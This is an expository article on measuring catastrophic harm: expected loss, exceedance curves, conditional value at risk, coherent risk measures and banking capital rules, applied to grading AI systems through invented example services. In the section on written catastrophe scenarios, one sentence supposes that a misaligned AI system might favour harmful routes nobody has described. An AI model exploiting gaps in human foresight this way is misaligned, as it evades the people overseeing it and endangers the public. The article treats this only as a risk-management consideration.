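# Measuring and limiting catastrophic harm: conditional value at risk, exceedance curves, F-N lines and disproportion factors, and their use in grading AI systems

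## Expected harm and what it leaves out

Risk analysis identifies what could go wrong with an activity or technology and estimates how likely each accident is and how much damage it would do. Engineers, insurers and regulators usually summarize the results as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of one death. Finance, insurance and the regulation of hazardous industries have all developed ways to treat disasters differently, either by giving the worst outcomes extra weight or by setting a separate limit on them. Researchers and regulators now face the same choice for AI systems.

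All of these methods start from a loss distribution, which gives the probabilities of all possible losses from one system over a stated period, here one year. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, derive it from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Expected harm is the mean of the loss distribution, in units such as deaths per year. The philosopher Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, calls this the standard meaning of "risk" in professional risk analysis.

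The probability of harm depends heavily on the stated period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of any one interaction with an AI system causing harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. If a service has a million conversations a year, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal accident, its chance of a fatal accident in the year is roughly one in ten.

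### Why grade an AI system this way

Grading an AI system by its error rate treats a wrong opening time and a wrong drug dose as equally bad. Weighting each error by its severity corrects this. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of AI advice on medical consultations, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, so ten mild harms count less than half as much as one severe harm.

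To measure the harm a system does in use, the grader needs to know how often things go wrong in the actual deployment, which a weighted test score doesn't measure. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon. They stress that this risk can change with the data, the hardware and the conditions of use, so it is not a property of the model alone.

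Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that the failure gets past the controls and harms someone, and the average severity of that harm. Say an AI agent mishandles one refund request in 100, checks catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, and the average mistake that slips through costs $200. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $200, or 20 cents per request. The operator can bring it down with a better model, better checks or a cap on refunds, and the formula puts all of these on one scale. (Srivastava treats harm from misuse and from intended behaviour separately, because neither needs a technical failure.)

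But the severity factor is already an average. An average of $200 could come from many mistakes that each lose $200, or from many trivial mistakes and a rare one that empties the account.

### Three services with the same expected harm

Take three invented AI services, each with at most one accident a year:

| Service | Yearly chance of an accident | Deaths in an accident | Expected harm (deaths a year) |
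|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| B | 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 |
| C | 0.02 | varies, 5 on average | 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 |

The probability that one of Service C's accidents kills more than n people is n^−1.25, for any n from 1 upwards. The formula allows fractions of a death, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The average toll is the area under the curve of these probabilities. Every accident kills at least one person, so the area from 0 to 1 is 1. The area from 1 upwards is 1/0.25 = 4, so the average is 5 deaths per accident.

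The three services have the same expected harm, but their track records would look very different. Service A kills about three people over thirty years, one at a time. Service B has a 97% chance of killing nobody in that time. Service C has an accident about once in fifty years. More than half of its accidents kill fewer than two people, but about three in a thousand kill more than 100, and the formula sets no upper limit on the number of deaths.

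The quantile of the loss distribution at level p, which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest number x such that the year's loss is at most x with probability at least p. At p = 99% it is 1 death for service A, about 1.7 for service C and 0 for service B. The zero is correct, but it shows that a quantile contains no information about how severe the losses beyond the chosen level are.

Service C is also heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of exceeding a given loss falls slowly as the loss grows, roughly as a power of its size. The tail index α measures how fast it falls, and here α is 1.25. Each doubling of the death toll cuts the chance of exceeding it to about 42% of what it was, whether the toll rises from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. A lower α means a heavier tail, and if α is 1 or less, the mean of an unbounded loss is infinite.

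*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing catastrophic risks from AI, offers the exponential distribution as one simple model of loss size. With the same average of 5 deaths, this distribution gives an accident about a two-in-a-billion chance of killing more than 100 people, compared with about three in a thousand for service C. Two analysts could therefore agree on how often accidents happen and on the average toll, but differ by a factor of more than a million on the chance of a disaster.

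### What the mean does well

Expected harms can be added together, even if the accidents are linked. A regulator who oversees 1,000 services with an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year each can expect 100 deaths a year in total, whatever the mix of A, B and C. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this to estimate how much harm AI adds to cyberattacks. For each route of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract what the figure would be without AI. They then add up the results for all routes.

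Quantiles don't add like this. Each service of type B has a 99% quantile of zero, but among 1,000 such services with independent accidents, there is a 63% chance that at least one kills 100 people in a given year.

The mean also uses every outcome. If service B's accident killed 10,000 people instead of 100, its 99% quantile would stay at zero, but its expected harm would rise from 0.1 to 10 deaths a year. The disaster enters the sum at its full size, so the common complaint that averages overlook disasters is wrong as stated. However, a mean of 0.1 deaths a year doesn't show whether the harm comes from many small accidents or one large one.

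Over many independent systems the pattern matters less, because the bad luck of a few tends to average out. But if the 1,000 services of type B all run on one model and fail together, the expected total is still 100 deaths a year, but on average one year in 1,000 has 100,000 deaths and the rest have none. Averaging can also fail when losses are heavy-tailed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, warns that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. With a heavy enough tail, a single loss can be far larger than the losses on all the other policies combined, and selling more policies then adds exposure faster than it adds premiums to pay for it.

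### Ranking, passing and spending

Whether the mean is good enough depends on what the grade is for.

Harm estimates need the least accuracy when they are used to rank systems, because only the order counts. If an analyst overestimates every system's harm tenfold, the ranking stays the same. *First, do NOHARM* relies on this by choosing its weights of 1, 8 and 24 through a search for values that keep the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible way to build a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and it would be a mistake to use those weights to set a safety budget.

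Passing or failing a system means comparing an absolute figure with a limit, so a tenfold error in the figure can reverse the verdict. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines frequency, probability and harm into an expected annual damage that regulators or developers can compare with a threshold. The figure and the threshold must measure the same thing. Anterola and colleagues compare their results with the $1 billion damage threshold in SB-53, California's law on frontier AI, but caution that their figures are yearly totals over all routes of attack, while the law's figure refers to a single incident. The law also specifies death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Service B's only possible accident would kill 100 people, which exceeds that number even though its expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year.

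How much to spend on a safety fix depends on how much harm it would remove. If a society is willing to pay $10 million to prevent one death (a round number for illustration), a fix that ends all accidents is worth $1 million a year for each of the three services. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that common units such as expected deaths help companies spend consistently across risks as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concede that the estimates do this without a pass mark. A pass mark also doesn't determine whether a system that already passes should get another million dollars of safety work.

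### Two different complaints about the mean

People may look beyond expected harm because they want to give disasters more weight or because they distrust the estimate. These reasons are separate but easy to confuse.

Caring more about disasters is a matter of values. Someone who thinks a hundred deaths at once are worse than a hundred separate deaths would grade service B below service A even if they knew every number in the table exactly. Kaplan and Garrick reject the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates an unlikely large accident with a likely small one, "clearly not the same thing at all". They regard the whole curve of losses as the risk, and the mean as too small a summary of it. The two accidents do differ, but to call the large one worse, we need a further reason to give deaths more weight when they happen together. An insurer has such a reason. For the same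 expected loss, it must hold far more capital against service B than against service A, because it might have to pay for 100 deaths at once.

Hansson also objects to judging risks by probability-weighted averages, mostly for other reasons. These averages leave out who imposes the risk, whether the people exposed to it consented, and who gets the benefits. Giving extra weight to large accidents doesn't account for any of these.

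Someone can be willing to compare systems by their true expected harm and still distrust an estimate of it because the evidence is weak. An inspector who watches service C for fifty years might see one accident, with the median toll of 1.7 deaths. From that record, the inspector would estimate an expected harm of about 0.035 deaths a year, roughly a third of the true figure. Accidents that kill more than 100 people account for nearly a third of service C's expected harm but only 0.3% of its accidents, so the inspector will almost certainly never see one.

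Expert judgement only partly fills the gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which measures risk as expected yearly losses, compared estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts for the same ransomware scenario. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. The resulting estimates of how much AI raises total risk differed in places by more than a factor of ten. The comparison covers only one scenario, and there is no true answer to check either group against. Still, the two groups disagreed most about the quantities, which have no natural upper limit. The paper says that damage per attack is likely to be heavy-tailed and that people find it hard to estimate extreme events by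 intuition, and it recommends modelling the extremes separately.

An estimate of expected harm can also leave out accidents that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick describe a critic who refuses to trust any risk analysis for this reason, and they reply that the analyst can add an "other" category to the list of possible accidents and give it a probability. This reply is incomplete, because to calculate expected harm the analyst also needs the size of the unforeseen losses, which is harder to defend than their probability. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for risk limits to settle whether to release a model, though they think the limits should inform that decision.

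The two complaints need different remedies. Giving disasters more weight requires a different measure. But if the problem is an unreliable estimate, a new measure can make it worse, because a measure built on the worst outcomes depends most on the part of the distribution with the least data. More caution about the inputs makes sense in that case. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* mentions the option of using an upper quantile of the estimated probability of harm, which is a quantile of the analyst's uncertainty, not of the losses. The curves from the cyber risk models are easy to misread in the same way. They show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not the chance of an unusually bad year.

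### Four tools and their notation

An exceedance curve shows the probability or frequency of losses at or above each size, so it covers the whole loss distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level p is the average loss over the worst 1 − p share of outcomes, which is the worst 1% when p is 99%. A criterion line is a limit drawn on an exceedance curve for deaths, and its slope s sets how quickly the permitted frequency must fall as the death toll rises. An operator may refuse a safety measure only when its cost exceeds its benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor D.

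The grader chooses p, s and D, but the tail index α has to come from evidence because it describes the losses themselves.

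## Loss exceedance curves

An exceedance curve shows the probability that a year's loss will reach or exceed each given size. The curve never rises as the size increases, because every year with at least 100 deaths is also a year with at least 10.

Kaplan and Garrick show how to build the curve by hand. The analyst lists the possible accidents in order of severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Say a service has three possible accidents, at most one of which can happen in a year: 100 deaths with probability 0.001, 10 deaths with probability 0.01, and 1 death with probability 0.1. The chance of 100 or more deaths is then 0.001, the chance of 10 or more is 0.011, and the chance of 1 or more is 0.111. These points form a staircase, and Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth curve through it because each entry on the list is a category. "Pipe break", for instance, covers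 breaks of many sizes that do slightly different amounts of damage. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an engineering textbook, teaches the same tabular method.

The curves are older than the 1981 paper. Kaplan and Garrick take their best-known examples from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. One of its graphs shows how often man-made accidents, such as air crashes and dam failures, kill at least a given number of people.

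Adding up probabilities works only if the accidents exclude one another. If several can happen in the same year, analysts usually run simulations, as insurers do for hurricanes and earthquakes with their catastrophe models. The analyst gives each scenario a yearly frequency and a distribution of severities. For each simulated year, a computer draws the number of times each scenario happens and a loss for each occurrence. After simulating many years, the analyst plots the share of years with a loss at or above each size.

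Estimating the tail of the curve takes many simulated years. For service C, 10,000 years would contain about 200 accidents, of which about 11 would kill 10 or more people. But there is a 53% chance that none would kill 100 or more, in which case the curve would end below 100 deaths. A million years would contain about 63 accidents of that size, enough to estimate their probability to within 10 or 15%. Simulating more years makes the calculation more precise but adds no evidence about how often real accidents happen.

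### The largest event and the yearly total

An analyst can sort the simulated years by their largest single loss, which gives what insurers call the occurrence curve, or by their total loss, which gives the aggregate curve. The two curves are identical for services A, B and C because none of these services has more than one accident a year.

The single-event curve and the curve for total yearly harm differ when more than one accident can happen in a year. Suppose a company runs 100 independent copies of service A. No accident kills more than one person, so the single-event curve is zero above one death. But the expected total is 10 deaths a year, and the chance of 10 or more is 55%. A single-incident threshold like the one in SB-53 requires the single-event curve, while a limit on total yearly harm requires the curve for the total.

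*Dark Speculation* borrows a standard insurance model that produces both curves, the compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of accidents so far and each Z is the loss from one accident. Accidents arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, so a quiet decade makes the next year neither safer nor more dangerous. The losses are independent draws from one severity distribution and have no connection with the number of accidents. The expected loss per year is λ times the average severity.

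Under this model, the single-event curve is 1 − exp(−λ × P(Z ≥ z)), the chance that at least one accident in a year causes a loss of z or more. The total loss for the year rarely has such a simple formula, so analysts simulate it. If service C followed this model with λ = 0.02, it would have two or more accidents in only about one year in 5,000, so its two curves would be almost identical.

F-N curves, the version for deaths in major-hazard regulation, plot the yearly frequency of accidents instead of the probability of a bad year.

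### Return periods and the area under the curve

The return period of a loss is one divided by the yearly probability of reaching it. A loss of 100 deaths has a return period of 1,000 years for service B and about 16,000 years for service C. Next year's chance of an accident is the same whether or not one happened this year, though people often misread a return period as a schedule. Service B has a 63% chance of at least one such accident in 1,000 years.

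A return period also depends on how many systems are running. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites the US aviation regulator's limit on failures that would prevent a safe landing, one per billion flight hours, and converts it to one per 114,155 aircraft years. The conversion assumes that each aircraft flies around the clock. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, a failure rate exactly at the limit would mean one failure about every 11 years. The return period for a single copy of an AI system likewise has to be divided by the number of copies in use.

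The area under the annual-total curve is the expected harm. The curve's height at one death is the probability that a year has a first death, its height at two is the probability that it has a second, and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of deaths per year. The area is 0.1 for all three services. Service A's is a rectangle 0.1 high and 1 wide, service B's is 0.001 high and 100 wide, and service C's is 0.02 times its average toll of 5 deaths. The area under the single-event curve can differ from the expected harm. For the 100 copies of service A, it is almost exactly 1, although the expected harm is 10 deaths a year.

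Analysts usually put both axes on logarithmic scales, which make it impossible to judge the area by eye. A typical curve in Kaplan and Garrick bends downwards on these scales and ends at a maximum possible damage. Service C's curve becomes a straight line that never ends. A quarter of its area lies beyond 100 deaths, where the curve is lower than 1 in 15,000. (Accidents that large account for nearly a third of the harm, because their first 100 deaths count too.)

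### When the curves cross

| Deaths in the year | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.0000036 |

Service B looks safer than service C for small accidents because it has so few of them. The curves cross at about 11 deaths, where 0.02 × n^−1.25 equals 0.001. Service C is safer from there up to 100 deaths. Above 100 deaths, service B is safer again because it can't kill more than 100 people.

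One system has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its curve is never higher than the other's and is lower for at least one loss size. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then prefer the first system, however much extra weight they give to disasters. Halving service C's accident rate would make it dominate the original version, because its curve would be half as high at every loss size.

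Dominance can't rank systems that have the same expected harm. If one system's curve were lower than another's at some points and never higher, the area under it would be smaller, and so would its expected harm. Two different curves with the same expected harm must therefore cross, as the curves for A, B and C do.

A large difference in expected harm doesn't guarantee dominance either. If service C's accident rate were cut by a factor of 1,000, its expected harm would fall to 0.0001 deaths a year, against 0.1 for service B. It still wouldn't dominate service B, because it could kill 101 people and service B could not. Most people would pick the improved service C without much hesitation, so dominance, though a very safe basis for a ranking, leaves many easy choices undecided.

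Kaplan and Garrick accept that crossing curves have no natural order. An analyst could score every loss and average the scores to get one number per curve, but they warn that this involves "a great loss of information". They would rather show the decision-maker both sets of curves and ask whether the safer design is worth its extra cost, because they think no risk is acceptable without some benefit in return. This approach suits an engineer choosing between two designs, but it suits a grader of AI systems much less well, because two inspectors could look at the same crossing curves and choose differently without either making a mistake.

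Ranking is even harder when there are several kinds of harm. Kaplan and Garrick then replace the curve with a surface. Their example, from rail shipments of spent nuclear fuel, is the probability that at least N people each receive at least a radiation dose D. For an AI system, the two axes might be deaths and financial losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* avoids the problem by counting all harm in dollars, though it acknowledges that cyberattacks can also cause physical harm and deaths.

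### From one curve to a band

The services have exact curves only because their numbers are invented. Suppose an analyst knows service C's accident rate but thinks its tail index α could be anything from 1.05 to 1.45. The chance of 10 or more deaths is then between 0.0007 and 0.0018, a factor of 2.5. The chance of 1,000 or more is between 0.0000009 and 0.000014, a factor of 16. Each value of α gives a different curve, and together the curves form a band that widens as the number of deaths increases.

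Kaplan and Garrick attach a level of confidence to each curve in the band. If the 90% curve has a height of 0.001 at 100 deaths, the analyst is 90% confident that the yearly frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths is no higher than 0.001.

The analyst can average the band back into a single curve, which gives the right probability at each size for one system over one year. But averaging hides the difference between bad luck and ignorance. For example, two versions of service B can have the same averaged curve. In the first, the analyst knows that the chance of an accident is 0.001 a year. In the second, there is a 1% chance that the underlying AI model has a flaw that causes an accident in one year out of ten, and otherwise there are no accidents.

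The two cases call for different decisions. A reliable test for the flaw would remove all of the risk in the second case and none in the first. If 1,000 services run on the same model, the first case means about one accident a year. The second means a 99% chance of no accidents and a 1% chance of about 100 every year.

The mean can also be an atypical estimate. In the ransomware scenario of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the mean of the human experts' distribution for total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

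A band built from expert judgement also depends on how well the experts judge their own uncertainty. The same study tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts and averaged 0.38. Some experts were probably overconfident, which would make the band too narrow.

### Six steps from benchmarks to yearly damage

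Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that an AI system's capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by an overlapping team at the organisation SaferAI, describes how to get from one to the other. The cyber study applies its six steps to AI-assisted attacks:

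1. Choose the scenarios. The methodology's example lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations, and the cyber study models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success is a product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack.
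3. Estimate these factors for attackers without useful AI, using incident data and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
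6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times and combine them into an expected yearly loss.

Step 5 takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario alone needed 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different cybersecurity experts, and one person checked for implausible answers.

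In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still for a future system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increase in all scenarios. The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They also tested the review process by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert. The expert objected to all three. This is a good sign that the expert was paying attention, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the remaining numbers were right.

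Each run of the simulation ends in an average, so the method doesn't yet produce an exceedance curve for yearly losses. If the experts knew service B's numbers exactly, every run would give 0.1 deaths a year, and the plot would not show that an accident with 100 deaths was possible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives two examples of claims the method could support. One is a given probability that annual damage exceeds some amount. The other is 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion, which is the only kind of claim the simulation supports.

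To produce the band, an outer loop would draw the uncertain factors, and an inner loop would simulate many years with those factors fixed. Each pass of the outer loop would yield one exceedance curve, and the curves from all the passes would form the band. The methodology lists this second loop as a possible extension but leaves it out for simplicity.

Even with a second loop, the model would need more work to estimate the far tail. It gives damage per attack a fixed maximum, so a larger loss from a single attack has a probability of zero. It doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people, making very bad years more likely. It also sets the allowance for unmodelled routes of attack to zero.

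### Written catastrophes and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* focuses on accidents that nobody has thought of yet. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The organisers would combine these estimates with data on real accidents, publish the story and the updated estimates, then repeat the process with a new story. Each story adds an accident rate and a severity to the compound Poisson model.

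The precedent is a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day, the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind speed. In the excerpt that *Dark Speculation* reproduces, the programme asks for the losses but not the probability of the attack. Underwriters of AI scenarios would have to estimate both, and the probability is arguably harder to estimate.

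The paper uses its model to calculate how much expected harm an analyst misses by not writing such stories. If a scenario has a rate of λ and an average loss of ξ, and the analyst would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the estimate of expected harm is too low by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a scenario like service B's accident and a π of 0.2, the gap is 0.08 deaths a year. This calculation takes the underwriters' figures as the standard, and the paper's basic model of their mistakes assumes that errors about losses average out to zero, which is generous when there is no real event to check them against. The paper also considers overanxious underwriters, whose inflated estimates could lead a regulator to block a system without good reason. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers should help, since the underwriters have no stake in the story.

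Other assumptions matter more for the shape of the curve. Attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. If the average accident rate stays the same, clustering leaves expected harm unchanged but makes the worst years worse. The paper's results on variance apply only when losses have a finite variance, and service C's losses don't. Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because malicious people could learn from them and a misaligned AI system might favour routes that nobody has described. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios private because of the risk from misaligned AI, although this means sharing less information.

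All of this is still a proposal. *Dark Speculation* contains a mathematical model and an invented story about a nerve agent on the New York subway, but no underwriter's estimates for an AI scenario.

A trial would also have to specify what each probability refers to. Details help an underwriter estimate the damage, but they also make the exact scenario very unlikely. For example, the probability of a bomb on one street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is close to zero. An exceedance curve needs the probability of the whole class of attacks that the scenario represents, and the classes must not overlap, or some disasters will be counted twice.

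## Conditional value at risk and other averages of the worst outcomes

The exceedance curves of services A, B and C cross, so the curves alone can't rank the services. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level p is the average loss over the worst 1 − p share of outcomes. It reduces the far end of each curve to one number. Bank regulators call it expected shortfall.

Value at risk (VaR), the quantile at the same level, marks only where the worst share begins. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, write CVaR as an average of all the VaRs above level p:

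CVaR_p = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_q dq, with q running from p to 1

CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level, so a limit on CVaR automatically limits VaR too.

### When the cut falls inside a single value

If losses vary smoothly, CVaR is the average of all losses above VaR. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines expected shortfall this way in its market risk rules. The shortcut fails when a single value, called an atom, has a substantial probability. All three services have an atom at zero deaths, and services A and B have another at the death toll of their only possible accident.

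For service B at the 99% level, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.1% with 100 deaths and another 0.9% with none, so CVaR is (0.001 × 100 + 0.009 × 0)/0.01 = 10. VaR is 0, so averaging only the losses above VaR gives 100. Including losses equal to VaR brings in every possible year and gives the ordinary mean, 0.1. These three definitions would give the same value if losses had a continuous distribution.

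Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, choose the definition that gives 10. They split the atom, taking only as much of the probability at VaR as they need to make the tail exactly 1 − p wide. For a list of possible losses, this gives

CVaR = [(P(L ≤ VaR) − p) × VaR + Σ (probability × loss)] / (1 − p)

where L is the year's loss and the sum covers only losses above VaR. For service A at 99%, VaR is 1 and no larger loss is possible, so CVaR is (1 − 0.99) × 1/0.01 = 1.

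The choice of definition can change a developer's grade. Suppose service B gets worse, so that 0.9% of all years, previously free of accidents, now have one that kills one person. VaR at 99% is still 0, but the average of all losses above it falls from 100 to 10.9 because it now includes the small accidents. A developer graded on that average could improve its grade by adding minor accidents. CVaR with the split atom rises from 10 to 10.9, as it should. Any harm estimate built from a list of scenarios has atoms, so a grader should check which definition the software uses.

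### Scores at four levels

| Level p | A: VaR | A: CVaR | B: VaR | B: CVaR | C: VaR | C: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 11 | 55 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 347 |

For service C at levels above 98%, VaR is (0.02/(1 − p))^0.8 and CVaR is five times as large. The factor of five is α/(α − 1), where α is the tail index, here 1.25. This factor grows without limit as α falls towards 1, and CVaR is infinite at every level when α is 1 or below.

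At 90%, all three services have a CVaR of 1. None of them has an accident in more than 10% of years, so the worst 10% of years contains all the harm, and CVaR is the expected harm of 0.1 divided by 0.1. Whenever the chance of any loss is smaller than the tail, 1 − p, CVaR is the mean divided by 1 − p, so it ranks systems exactly as the mean does. For a system with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident, even CVaR at 99.9% adds no information beyond the mean.

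All three services have the same CVaR at levels up to 90%. Above that, service A's stays at 1 while the others' rise. If one system's CVaR is no higher than another's at every level and lower at some, as service A's is here, it has second-order stochastic dominance over the other. Anyone who thinks the same expected harm is worse when it comes in rarer, larger accidents will prefer the dominant system. First-order dominance can't rank service A against the other two because the exceedance curves cross.

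Service B is worse than service C at the 99% and 99.9% levels, but C is worse at 99.99%. Their scores are equal near 99.95%, where both are 100. Above that level, B stays at 100 because its accident can't get any bigger, while C's score grows about sixfold each time the tail becomes ten times narrower.

### The minimization formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without finding VaR first:

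CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − p) }

Here E means the expected value. We can think of t as a reserve that an operator sets aside for losses. The second term is the expected loss beyond the reserve, multiplied by 1/(1 − p), which is 100 at the 99% level.

Raising t by one unit adds 1 to the first term. It also cuts the excess by one unit in every outcome where the loss is larger than t, which lowers the second term by P(L > t)/(1 − p). Raising t therefore reduces the sum as long as P(L > t) is greater than 1 − p, so the minimum is at VaR. There, the second term is the average amount by which losses in the tail exceed VaR, and adding VaR gives the average loss in the tail. This also holds when the loss distribution has atoms, because an outcome exactly at VaR has an excess of zero.

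For service B and any t between 0 and 100, the expression is t + 0.001 × (100 − t)/(1 − p). At 99% this equals 10 + 0.9t, which is lowest at t = 0, so CVaR is 10. At 99.99% it equals 1,000 − 9t, which is lowest at t = 100, so CVaR is 100. At exactly 99.9% it equals 100 for every t in the range. VaR is by definition the lowest such t, which is 0, but any increase in the level raises it to 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev call such instability "distressing" in a measure that governs large sums of money. They prove that CVaR always changes continuously with the level.

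The formula is most useful for choosing between designs. An engineer can search over the design and t together, which is much easier than recalculating the tail for each design. With simulated years, the expected value becomes an ordinary average. If the losses are also linear in the engineer's choices, standard linear programming software can find the best design. The engineer can set several limits, such as a CVaR of at most 5 deaths at 99% and 50 deaths at 99.9%, and look for the cheapest set of safeguards that meets them all.

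Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a portfolio of large-company shares, US government bonds and small-company shares. They assumed normally distributed returns and a binding minimum on the expected return. Under those assumptions, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest variance, so they could check their result against the known minimum-variance portfolio. CVaR would therefore have added nothing to variance minimization in this test. It matters when losses are lopsided or heavy-tailed, as accident losses usually are.

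### Four axioms for a risk measure

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called any measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is never larger than another's, whatever happens, its score is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of c to every outcome adds c to the score.
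- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the score.
- Subadditivity: the score of two systems together is no higher than the sum of their separate scores.

CVaR satisfies all four. VaR fails subadditivity. For example, two independent copies of service B each have a VaR of 0 at 99.9%. But the chance that at least one has an accident is just under 0.2%, which is more than 0.1%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. A company could exploit this by splitting a dangerous operation into parts that each have a VaR of 0.

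The CVaR of each copy at 99.9% is 100 deaths. For the pair, the worst 0.1% of years includes a one-in-a-million chance of 200 deaths, and the rest of that tail has 100 deaths. The pair's CVaR is the average over that tail, 100.1 deaths, well below the two copies' combined CVaR of 200.

CVaR is also higher when systems fail together. Suppose both copies of service B run on one model, so that a single flaw causes both accidents in the same year. There is then a 0.1% chance each year of 200 deaths. Expected harm is 0.2 deaths a year, the same as for the independent pair, but CVaR at 99.9% rises from 100.1 to 200. VaR falls from 100 to 0, which makes the linked pair look safer. With 1,000 copies, CVaR is about 570 deaths if they fail independently and 100,000 if they all fail together.

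Subadditivity compares the risk of the sum of two given losses with the risks of those losses taken separately. Critics object that merging two banks can create new risk, because the failure of one part can now bring down the other. They are right about mergers, but such a merger changes the losses themselves, which the axiom takes as given. Similarly, if an operator connects two AI agents and the connection creates new ways for them to fail, the analyst has to model the connected system from scratch.

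Many measures besides CVaR are coherent. Wang and Zitikis propose a different set of four axioms, which only the CVaR family satisfies. They keep monotonicity and require that the score depend only on the loss distribution. They also require that increasingly accurate approximations of the losses never end up understating the score. The last axiom, "no reward for concentration", requires that there be some stress event for which the scores of two risks add up if both have their worst losses in that event. This axiom suits AI services that share a model, although a grader can apply it only after finding out that the services share a weakness.

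### Why bank regulators changed measures

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, has let banks use their own models to calculate capital for market risk since a 1996 amendment. VaR at 99% became the standard measure. In May 2012 the committee proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, which "better captures 'tail risk'", according to the law firm CMS's summary, *BIS* (2012). The committee confirmed the change in 2016 and revised the standard in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). BIS rules now require banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall daily at 97.5%.

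The lower level keeps the two measures almost equal when losses follow a normal distribution. With a mean of zero, VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and CVaR at 97.5% is 2.34. The measures differ more when the tail is heavier or the losses come in jumps. VaR at 99% is 1 for service A, 0 for B and 1.7 for C, while CVaR at 97.5% is 1 for A and 4 for both B and C. Moving from VaR to CVaR would take service B from needing no capital to needing more than service A.

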